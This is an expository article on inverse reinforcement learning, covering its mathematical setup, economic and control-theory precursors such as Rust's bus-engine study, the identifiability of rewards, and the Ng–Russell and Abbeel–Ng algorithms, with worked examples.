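# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring reward and utility functions from observed behaviour

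## The problem: working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. An observer records the agent's actions and the situations in which it took them, then looks for a reward function, a numerical score for each situation, that would make those actions sensible. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Economists and control engineers had versions of the idea decades before it had this name.

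A driver slows from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour shortly before a school. Concern for the children is the most obvious explanation, but the driver may only want to avoid a fine, know about a speed bump, or be about to turn in at the gate to collect a daughter. More observations help somewhat. If the same driver goes past at 50 on Sundays, the bump is probably not the reason, though the fine still could be if the lower limit applies only in school hours. These inferences depend as much on facts about the street as on the driver's behaviour, and a computer needs exact descriptions of both to make them.

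### A model of someone choosing

Researchers usually model the agent's decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the driver, a state might include the car's position and speed and whether children are nearby, and the actions are to brake or to hold speed.

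A policy, written π, is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value from a starting state is the reward the agent can expect to collect by following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, with s₀ = s

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. To compare single actions one needs a second quantity, the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards:

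Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

A table with a separate reward for every state soon grows unmanageable, so many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The observer chooses the features φ and then has to find only the weights w. Suppose two features matter to the driver, progress and danger. Progress is 1 at 50 km/h and 0.6 at 30 km/h. Danger is 1 when the car passes the children at 50 km/h, and otherwise 0. If the weights are 1 and −2, passing the school fast earns 1 − 2 = −1 and passing it slowly earns 0.6. The car needs one time step to slow down, so the driver must decide a step early, when both choices still earn the same reward. If γ = 0.9 and the rest of the journey is the same, braking is better by 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.

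A perfect optimiser with these weights would brake every single morning. Real drivers don't, and under strict optimality one morning at 50 would refute every reward function that favours braking. Most modern methods therefore assume softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over the available actions a′

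The parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. At β = 0 our driver chooses at random. At β = 1 the driver brakes on about 81% of mornings, at β = 3 on nearly 99%, and as β grows further the behaviour approaches strict optimality. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the same formula with λ = 1/β, so a larger λ makes the action probabilities more equal.

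Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast two accounts of where the randomness comes from, both of which lead to the same formula. In the economists' account, the driver always picks the best action but knows things that the observer doesn't, such as being late for work. If those hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, the observer sees exactly softmax behaviour. In the machine-learning account, the agent has a direct preference for some randomness in its policy. Other IRL researchers treat departures from the best action as plain error. The choice of account hardly matters for predicting what the driver will do the next morning, but it matters a good deal for deciding what the driver wanted on the morning of the fast pass. The fast pass was the right choice on the first account and a mistake on the last.

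### Russell's question

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem under its present name, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if one is available. Arora and Doshi give the form that became standard, which is to find the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions) in an MDP whose reward function is missing.

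The school example can be solved by hand. Suppose the observer knows the street and has seen the driver brake on 81 mornings out of 100. Under softmax choice, the log odds of braking, ln(81/19) ≈ 1.45, equal β times the gap in value between braking and holding speed. If β and the weight on progress are both fixed at 1, the inferred weight on danger is about −2. If β is fixed at 2 instead, the inferred weight is about −1.2. The driver's record is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about reliability has changed. More generally, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that arose immediately with the first IRL algorithms.

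Russell wanted an answer for two reasons, one scientific and one practical. The scientific reason was that models of human and animal behaviour often take the reward as given, although it is usually the least certain part. A foraging bee, for example, presumably weighs nectar against flight distance and the risk of predators, but nobody knows the relative weights in advance. With IRL, researchers would measure those weights instead of assuming them. The practical reason was to teach machines by example, which is called apprenticeship learning. Ng and Russell (2000) give the same two uses in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Driving is the standard example of the second use. Most people can show how they drive more easily than they can explain it, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how hard it is to write down exactly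 how a driver should trade one desirable thing against another.

### Why not simply copy the actions?

If the aim is a machine that drives like the demonstrator, behavioural cloning is a more direct method. It uses supervised learning to fit a rule from states to actions on the recorded pairs, without inferring a reward. It needs no model of the street and no assumption that the demonstrator chose well, and it may be enough where conditions stay the same.

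If the school moves to the next street, a car that has learnt only to brake at a certain spot will brake for an empty building. But a car with the right weights on progress and danger can work out a new policy. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make the old policy useless while leaving the reward intact.

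Economists know a close relative of this argument as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas observed in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a rule fitted under the old policy mispredicts behaviour under the new one. Rawat and Rust give a Danish example. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been one of the world's highest and has varied little, so there was hardly any data on how Danes behave when the tax is low. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off, the last of which no summary of past purchases could have shown.

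That is the strongest case for inferring rewards. But two reward functions that predict the same behaviour on the old street can predict different behaviour on the new one, so IRL's advantage over cloning depends on how good the grounds are for choosing between them.

### Older forms of the problem

The simplest precursor of inverse reinforcement learning is Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of consumer choice, later known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson took prices, budgets and purchases as known, and assumed that the shopper would not choose the second basket on another day when the first was affordable. The theory ranks baskets but does not measure how much better one is than another. It also treats each purchase separately, so it does not cover actions taken for the sake of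 what comes next, such as braking early.

Control engineering extended the inverse problem to behaviour over time. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed it for control laws, the feedback rules that a device such as an autopilot uses to set its controls from the present state of the aircraft. He took both the controlled system and the law as known, restricted both to linear equations with constant coefficients, and looked for a quadratic cost (a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort) that the law would minimise. Not every law minimises such a cost. Kalman proved that, under his conditions, a law does so exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

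Within a year, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the method to people in a report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*. They began with a complaint that designers of reward functions would still recognise. Engineers were supposed to specify a performance index and compute the best controller for it, but in practice they tried one index after another until the result looked good, so the real criterion was their own judgement. Obermayer and Muckler proposed to start from skilled human operators and compute what those operators were optimising.

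Their operators did tracking tasks, watching an error on a display and moving a control to cancel it. The two researchers used published equations that others had fitted to operators' responses, and ran no new trials. They dropped the term for reaction time, set the weight on control effort to 1, and solved for the weights on the squared state variables. For the simplest tracking model, with a system of one state variable, gain K and decay rate a, the weight on squared error is K(K + 2a). Holding this weight constant predicts a regularity that earlier experimenters had reported.

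The more complicated cases gave poor results. In one data set, all eight conditions gave a negative weight on the third state variable, which would mean the operators were trying to increase that kind of error. Obermayer and Muckler suspected the fitted equations, which left out some of the quantities that operators may have been responding to. In one case, they showed that adding a modest response to a missing variable removed the negative weight. They also allowed that people might minimise something other than a sum of squares. With generally one subject per condition, the data could not determine which explanation was right.

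*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) comes much closer to IRL as Russell later posed it. The demonstrator was Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine and pay running costs that rose with mileage, or replace it and start again from zero mileage. Operations researchers had long derived the best replacement rule from given costs. Rust described his own procedure in a footnote: "I go backwards and infer the objective function".

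He had ten years of monthly odometer readings and replacement records for 104 buses. He used the odometer readings to estimate how fast mileage accumulates, which gave him the transition probabilities. He fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 and assumed that Zurcher minimised expected discounted costs. He could not observe the routine running costs, the breakdowns, or the value Zurcher placed on the goodwill of stranded passengers, so he inferred them together as a single cost that rises with mileage.

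A strict rule such as "replace at so many miles" could not fit the records, because replacements happened anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Rust therefore allowed for factors that Zurcher knew about but the data did not show, such as a full workshop or a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly, and assumed that these factors followed the distribution that produces softmax choice. For each guess at the costs, an inner loop solved the MDP to find the policy Zurcher would follow, and an outer loop adjusted the guess to make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. One round took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Many IRL algorithms still use these nested loops, and the computing time they need has motivated much of the later work.

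From the choices alone, Rust could infer the costs only relative to the size of the hidden influences. To convert them to dollars, he needed a separate figure, the average cost of $9,499 for replacing an engine in the newer buses. On that scale, Zurcher behaved as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, or by $225 at 300,000 miles. For an older group of buses, the rise was $1.70 per 5,000 miles. Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier, although each replacement cost about a quarter more. This makes sense if he believed that their running costs rose more than twice as fast.

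The records were much less informative about his patience. Changing the discount factor to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the fit, because a less patient manager and a manager facing more expensive engines would both delay replacement. Rust could test the extreme case, in which Zurcher ignored the future altogether, and wrote that the data clearly rejected it, which was a little too strong. When Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw odometer files for the older buses, the p-value for this test moved from 0.053 to 0.078, and neither value is significant at the conventional 5% level. A fuller replication with the same title covered all twelve of Rust's original estimates and found p-values essentially the same as his. Rust argued more convincingly, from knowledge of buses rather than from Zurcher's choices, that a short-sighted Zurcher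 would have had to believe in an implausibly steep rise in running costs.

Every IRL method since has combined observed behaviour, a model of the world, and an assumption about how the agent chooses. Each method looks for a reward that would lead an agent choosing in that way, in that world, to behave as observed. A mistake in the model or in the assumption about choice can therefore make the agent appear to have a strange desire, which is probably why the operators seemed to want more error.

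## The first algorithms: a grid world and a car on a hill

Ng and Russell published the first algorithms under the name of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In the simplest case they considered, the observer knows all the states and transition probabilities, what the demonstrator does in every state, and that this policy is optimal. The observer has to infer only the reward, but a large set of rewards fits the policy. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and all three of their algorithms had to deal with it.

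### When is a known policy optimal?

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and P_π the same table for the demonstrator's policy π. The value of following π is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up next:

V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is below 1. Each row of the inverse contains the expected number of future visits to every state, with later visits counting less, so multiplying the inverse by R turns rewards into values.

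The policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by taking some other action once and then going back to π. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the expected value of the next state, which must be at least as high under π as under any alternative: P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved:

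(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0, for every other action a

With 25 states and four actions, this gives 75 linear inequalities, and a reward fits the policy if and only if it satisfies all of them. R = 0 always does, since both sides are then zero. So does any reward that is the same in every state, because every action is then equally good.

A small example shows how many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. An agent lives in a flat with two rooms, which give rewards r₁ and r₂, and at each step it can stay or switch rooms. It moves to room 2 and stays there. With γ = 0.9, being in room 2 is worth 10r₂ and being in room 1 is worth r₁ + 9r₂. The difference is r₂ − r₁, so the agent's behaviour is optimal exactly when r₂ ≥ r₁. Rewards of 0 and 1 fit, as do 0.3 and 0.4, −50 and 7, or 0 and 0.

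### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell's answer was to prefer rewards under which the demonstrator's choices look clearly right. In each state, they took the margin between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action, and they looked for the reward with the largest total margin. They also subtracted a penalty on the size of the rewards, because they considered small and mostly zero rewards simpler:

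maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

The minimum is over the actions that the demonstrator did not take in state s. R must satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may exceed a chosen limit R_max in absolute value, because otherwise scaling up the rewards could increase the margin without limit. This is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

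In the two-room flat, the margin is r₂ − r₁ in both rooms, so with R_max = 1 the programme maximises 2(r₂ − r₁) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|). If λ is below 2, the solution is r₁ = −1 and r₂ = 1, the most extreme values allowed. If λ is above 2, both rewards are zero. No value of λ returns rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, though the agent may well have had them. The observed behaviour requires only that r₂ ≥ r₁, and R_max and λ determine the rest of the solution.

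The difference would matter if the agent incurred a penalty, deducted from its reward, the first time it changed rooms. Moving to room 2 for good is worth 9(r₂ − r₁) more than staying in room 1. An agent with rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 would therefore accept a penalty of up to 0.9, but the programme's answer of −1 and 1 implies that it would accept up to 18.

Larger problems also have a threshold, λ₀, above which the inferred reward is zero everywhere. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the original advice to set λ just below λ₀, which should give the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. In the flat, a λ just below 2 still gives rewards of −1 and 1.

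### From a full policy to recorded trajectories

The second algorithm handles state spaces too large for a table. Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of d features, with each weight α_i between −1 and 1. Values are then weighted sums too, V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where V_i is the value the policy would have if feature i alone were the reward. With infinitely many states, the algorithm can't check every inequality, so it checks a large random sample. The chosen features may also be unable to express any nonzero reward that makes the policy exactly optimal, so the algorithm allows violations but penalizes them by counting a positive margin x as x and a negative one as 2x.

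The third algorithm needs recorded trajectories, a simulator, and a method for finding the best policy under any given reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the steps. The algorithm starts with a random policy as a rival to the demonstrator. It estimates each V_i at the starting state for both by averaging discounted feature totals over many runs. A linear programme then chooses the weights that put the demonstrator furthest ahead. The algorithm computes the best policy under those weights and adds it to the rivals. This new rival scores well under the current guess in a way the demonstrator did not. The algorithm repeats these steps until the reward seems satisfactory.

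Every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, much as each of Rust's guesses about bus engines required solving an MDP. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the procedure "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

### The grid and the car

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on problems whose true reward they had written themselves. The first was a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the episode ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of its moves go in a random direction instead. Only one square carries a reward. As λ rose, the inferred reward became simpler. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later reimplementation by Shaz-5, also obtained a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy.

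The second problem was the mountain car, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. The inferred reward could depend only on position, as a sum of 26 bell-shaped curves. Fischer describes the result as very close to the true reward after a few iterations. Ng and Russell tested the sampled-trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a unit square with noisy moves of length 0.2 and a reward of 1 in one corner. For this problem, Shaz-5 reports only "reasonable solutions."

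These results are encouraging for the algorithms, but they are weak evidence that behaviour reveals rewards. In the grid, the penalty favoured mostly zero rewards, and the true reward was zero on 24 of the 25 squares. In the mountain car, the choice of features ruled out any reward for speed in advance. A designer who knows the true reward can choose helpful assumptions without meaning to, but someone studying a bee or a bus manager doesn't have that knowledge.

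### What behaviour leaves open

Some of the ambiguity is the same in every environment. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's value, so the best policy stays the best. This unknown scale does not affect predictions of one person's choices, but it leaves no basis for adding that person's reward to someone else's. Adding 5 to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged when γ = 0.9 and the task never ends, because every policy's value rises by 50. When the task can end, adding a constant can change which policy is best. For example, adding 1 per step to the mountain car's reward removes the advantage of reaching the top.

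A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by taking action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole course of events these terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on the starting state alone, which no choice of the agent can alter. (If the task can end, the final state must have zero potential.)

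Shaping can completely change what a reward seems to be about without changing the optimal behaviour. Suppose that γ = 0.99 in the mountain car, and that every state short of the top has a potential of −100, while the top has a potential of 0. The reward for an ordinary step changes from −1 to −1 − 99 + 100 = 0, and the reward for the last step changes from −1 to −1 + 0 + 100 = 99. The original reward describes a driver who dislikes every moment of the journey, while the shaped reward describes one who doesn't mind the journey and is delighted to arrive.

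Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and positive scaling never change which policies are optimal, and that any other transformation changes them in at least some environment. Within one particular environment, the reward can vary much more without changing the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much, assuming unlimited data. For an optimal demonstrator, a reward fits if values can be assigned to states so that every optimal action achieves the value of its state and every other action falls short by any amount. If rewards may depend on actions, the penalty for leaving room 2 could therefore be small or large, and our agent would stay there in both cases.

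A demonstrator who makes softmax choices reveals more, because the frequency of inferior actions shows how inferior they are. With β = 1, an agent chooses "stay" in room 2 about 52% of the time if the rewards are 0.3 and 0.4, 71% if they are 0 and 1, and 86% if they are −1 and 1. An observer who knows β can therefore recover the scale of the rewards. If β is unknown, the observer can recover only the product of β and the reward, and if the whole choice model is unknown, the ambiguity is far worse.

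Shaping survives even a known β. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards consistent with a softmax policy are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state and turns out to be the agent's value function. (Their agent receives a bonus for randomness, which also enters into v.) A count explains the result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since those in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the flat, the observer learns two numbers and needs four.

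Setting v to zero everywhere gives one member of this family, the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it as a convenient representative of all the rewards that fit. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it, because it simply treats the agent's tendency to take an action as its liking for that action. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that an observer has found what the agent wanted.

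These theorems first covered finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general spaces, including continuous ones. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the reward is recoverable up to shaping and changes to the reward for events that never happen under the demonstrator's policy. The second exception is serious in practice because, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, many reward differences change the best policy only in states that the demonstrations never reached. For example, a careful driver's record contains few skids, so it is a poor guide to how that driver would weigh the options during one.

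### When the ambiguity matters

This need not matter much if a machine only has to act well where the demonstrator acted. Every reward that completely fits an optimal policy has the same best actions in that environment, provided the observer has excluded degenerate rewards that make other actions equally good. Skalse and colleagues show that most other kinds of data also suffice for this purpose. Abbeel and Ng proved that a program can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without recovering the demonstrator's reward. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) observed that earlier IRL work had mostly tried to mimic behaviour in the environments presented to the learner, which may be why the problem caused so little trouble.

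A new environment is different. Suppose the agent's true reward in the flat is 1 for each step that begins in room 2 and 0 for each step that begins in room 1. Shaping this reward with potentials of 0 for room 1 and 10 for room 2 gives the agent 9 for going to room 2, −9 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either room. In the original flat, pressing "switch" is the only way to change rooms, so an observer could also write the shaped reward as +9 for pressing "switch" in room 1 and −9 for pressing it in room 2.

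Suppose someone rewires the controls so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it where it is. The demonstrator, once used to the change, would still go to room 2 and remain there. A machine trained on the reward for pressing buttons would stay in room 1, which the demonstrator preferred to leave, and press "switch" forever, for a total value of 90. If the observer had attached the 9 points to the move itself, the machine would have behaved correctly, but the observer had no evidence from the original flat to favour one description over the other.

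A similar difficulty arises when outcomes are random. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, a reward of 10 for reaching A and a reward of 10 for reaching B both average 5, so the agent behaves identically under either. If the action later leads to A every time, the first reward averages 10 and the second 0. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on the next state. For actions whose transition probabilities have changed, any choice of new average rewards is matched by some reward function that fits the original behaviour perfectly. Without further assumptions, the observer therefore has no guarantee about the average rewards of those actions under the new probabilities.

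*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the softmax result back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, well before machine learning researchers proved it. Economists often respond by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, which removes exactly the n free numbers. This convention makes the answer unique but doesn't solve the problem. In the flat, setting "stay" to zero leaves only the reward of +9 and −9 for pressing "switch", which failed after the rewiring.

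Recent work offers other conventions for choosing a reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one by least squares, which gives statisticians a definite target, so they can study how quickly estimates approach it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to keep its linear programme from returning a constant reward. One of its remedies is to choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse. This closely resembles Ng and Russell's margin, but knowing that a particular policy is bad adds information that the demonstrations alone did not contain.

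### Data that narrow the answer

If the observer in the rewired flat had watched the demonstrator use both sets of controls, the button-pressing reward would have been ruled out at once. Amin and Singh (2016) turned this idea into a method in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treated different ways of writing the same reward as a superficial problem and concentrated on the ambiguity that arises when the observer has seen too few situations. If the observer is free to design the environments, the number needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d measures the size of the problem and ε is the permitted error. This is roughly like a guessing game in which each question halves the remaining possibilities. For observers with less freedom, they gave an algorithm that picks the environment that should shrink the set of possible rewards most. In a simple maze,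 it did much better than methods that used a single environment.

Cao and colleagues showed that observing a softmax demonstrator in two environments is typically enough to determine its reward up to an added constant, provided the reward stays the same and the environments differ enough. The reward is hard to determine from one environment because each choice reflects immediate reward and expected future value together. Changing the transition probabilities changes what each action leads to, and changing the discount factor changes how much the future counts. In the two-room flat, it would be enough to rewire the controls or to watch a second agent with the same reward and a different discount factor.

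This approach assumes that both people have the same reward, but people who differ in patience may well differ in what they enjoy. The equations offer a partial check. If no single reward explains both people's behaviour, their rewards differ, but a single reward can sometimes explain both even when they differ. Observing one person with a deadline avoids the problem. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less, and on the last step only the immediate reward and any final payoff count. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify the reward up to a constant if the final payoff is known, the actions have sufficiently varied effects, and the reward itself doesn't change over time. If the reward does change, there is again a free number for every state, now at every time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows this larger set of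 possible rewards with assumptions about sparsity and rank, which limit how complicated the reward can be.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition for two environments into a test that a computer can run before inferring a reward. The test stacks the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. With n states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. All 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions reached the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares, in which the agents' moves went astray at two different rates, also reached its required rank of 199, and the recovered reward matched the true one apart from a constant. In practice, transition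 probabilities are estimated, and small errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also derived a safety margin.

They also proved that if some part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does or where it is, as the weather does, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the full reward. For example, someone who loves sunshine and someone indifferent to it may run their errands in exactly the same way, since neither can make the sun shine.

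An observer who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to know the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues therefore asked when every reward that fits the observed environments also gives the right policy in a new one. They derived another rank test, which passes exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow the possible rewards any further. They tried it on a grid where wind pushes the agent. After four demonstrators, each with a different pattern of wind, further demonstrators added no information. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the best policy under winds that none of the four had faced.

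Their other example was a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, so full recovery required a rank of 799, but two versions of the firm with different amounts of randomness gave a rank of only 552. That was still enough to predict investment in a third, much more volatile version. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the test showed that even the constant was recoverable, and they recovered the true weights exactly.

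## Learning five driving styles from two-minute demonstrations

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng taught a simulated car to drive in five different styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The car learned each style from a two-minute recording of a person driving in the simulator. Their method infers a reward, but only as a step towards a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator.

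### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1. The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows π:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The feature expectations are a list of k numbers. Suppose γ = 0.9 and one feature is 1 whenever the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. A car that always drives in the right lane has a feature expectation of 10 for this feature, while a car that leaves the lane permanently after one step has a feature expectation of 1.

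A policy's value is a weighted sum of these totals, with the same weights as the reward:

value of π = w·μ(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

Two drivers with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good under any choice of weights, even if they never do the same thing at the same moment.

A near match is nearly as good. Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations and w* the true weights, and suppose that the program has found a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E. Then

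|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| = |w*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results never gives more than the product of their lengths. The second uses Abbeel and Ng's convention that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w* is also at most 1. Since the proof uses nothing else about w*, the bound holds for every candidate reward, and the observer doesn't have to choose between them.

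The features must include what the demonstrator cares about. If the true reward also depends on something they leave out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the part of the reward that no weighted sum of the features can express. The demonstrator doesn't have to be a good driver, because the guarantee only compares the program with the demonstrator, and a program that matches a bad driver's totals will drive about as badly.

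### Finding a match

The algorithm needs the same ingredients as Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories. It estimates μ_E from the demonstrations and then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
2. Among all weights of length at most 1, find those under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
3. Stop if t is no larger than ε.
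4. Otherwise, compute the best policy under these weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm differs from the earlier one mainly in that it limits the length of the weight vector as a whole, whereas Ng and Russell limited each weight separately. This makes step 2 a quadratic programme, the same problem that a support vector machine (a standard method for separating two groups of points) solves. Each policy's feature expectations form a point in k-dimensional space. A program can also blend policies by picking one at random at the start of each drive and following it to the end. The blend's feature expectations are the average of those of the separate policies, weighted by the probability of picking each one. The margin t is the distance from the demonstrator's point to the nearest blend.

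Abbeel and Ng called this the max-margin version. Their simpler projection version needs no quadratic programming, because it tracks only one blend, μ̄. Each round moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the newest policy's point. The next weights are μ_E − μ̄.

A small example shows how quickly this can work. Let the two features be time in the left lane and time in the right lane, with γ = 0.9, so that neither total can exceed 10. The demonstrator mostly keeps right and has μ_E = (2, 7). The random first policy mostly keeps left and has μ(0) = (8, 2). The first weights are the difference, (−6, 5), which penalise the left lane and reward the right one. Suppose that the best policy under these weights, given the traffic, has μ(1) = (1, 8). The line from the first policy to the second runs in the direction (−7, 6), and the nearest point to the demonstrator lies this fraction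 of the way along it:

[(−6)(−7) + 5 × 6] / [(−7)² + 6²] = 72/85 ≈ 0.85

The projected point is therefore about (2.07, 7.08). One round has cut the distance to the demonstrator from 7.8 to 0.11. A car that followed the second policy on 85% of its drives and the random one on the rest would be within 0.11 of the demonstrator's value, whatever weights the demonstrator puts on the two lanes. On each drive, though, the car would follow only one of the two policies, and the demonstrator may never have driven like either.

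The next weights are about (−0.07, −0.08), which penalise both lanes, including the one where the demonstrator spends most of the time. The demonstrator uses the middle lane slightly more than the blend does, so the new weights send the next policy there to make up the difference. In every round, the weights correct for what the program has found so far, so the last set does not necessarily describe the demonstrator's wishes better than the first. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward.

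When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection is as good as the demonstrator to within ε, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggested either having the program use the blend of policies nearest to the demonstrator or having a designer pick a policy that drives acceptably. By Carathéodory's theorem, the designer needs to look at no more than k + 1 policies.

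Two theorems limit the work involved. Both versions stop after a number of rounds that grows no faster than

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

and with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting policy is within ε of the demonstrator's value if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Neither formula includes the number of states, so a larger road network does not by itself require more demonstrations. But the second bound is very conservative. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, and an allowed loss of 1 on a scale where the highest possible value is 10, it puts the number of demonstrations sufficient for 95% confidence at about 19,000, while Abbeel and Ng used one for each driving style.

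### A comparison with copying

Before the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where they could measure performance because they had set the reward themselves. They divided the grid into 64 regions, each with its own feature and a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward. Moves went in an unintended direction as often as in Ng and Russell's smaller grid. The two versions of the algorithm approached the demonstrator's feature expectations at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster.

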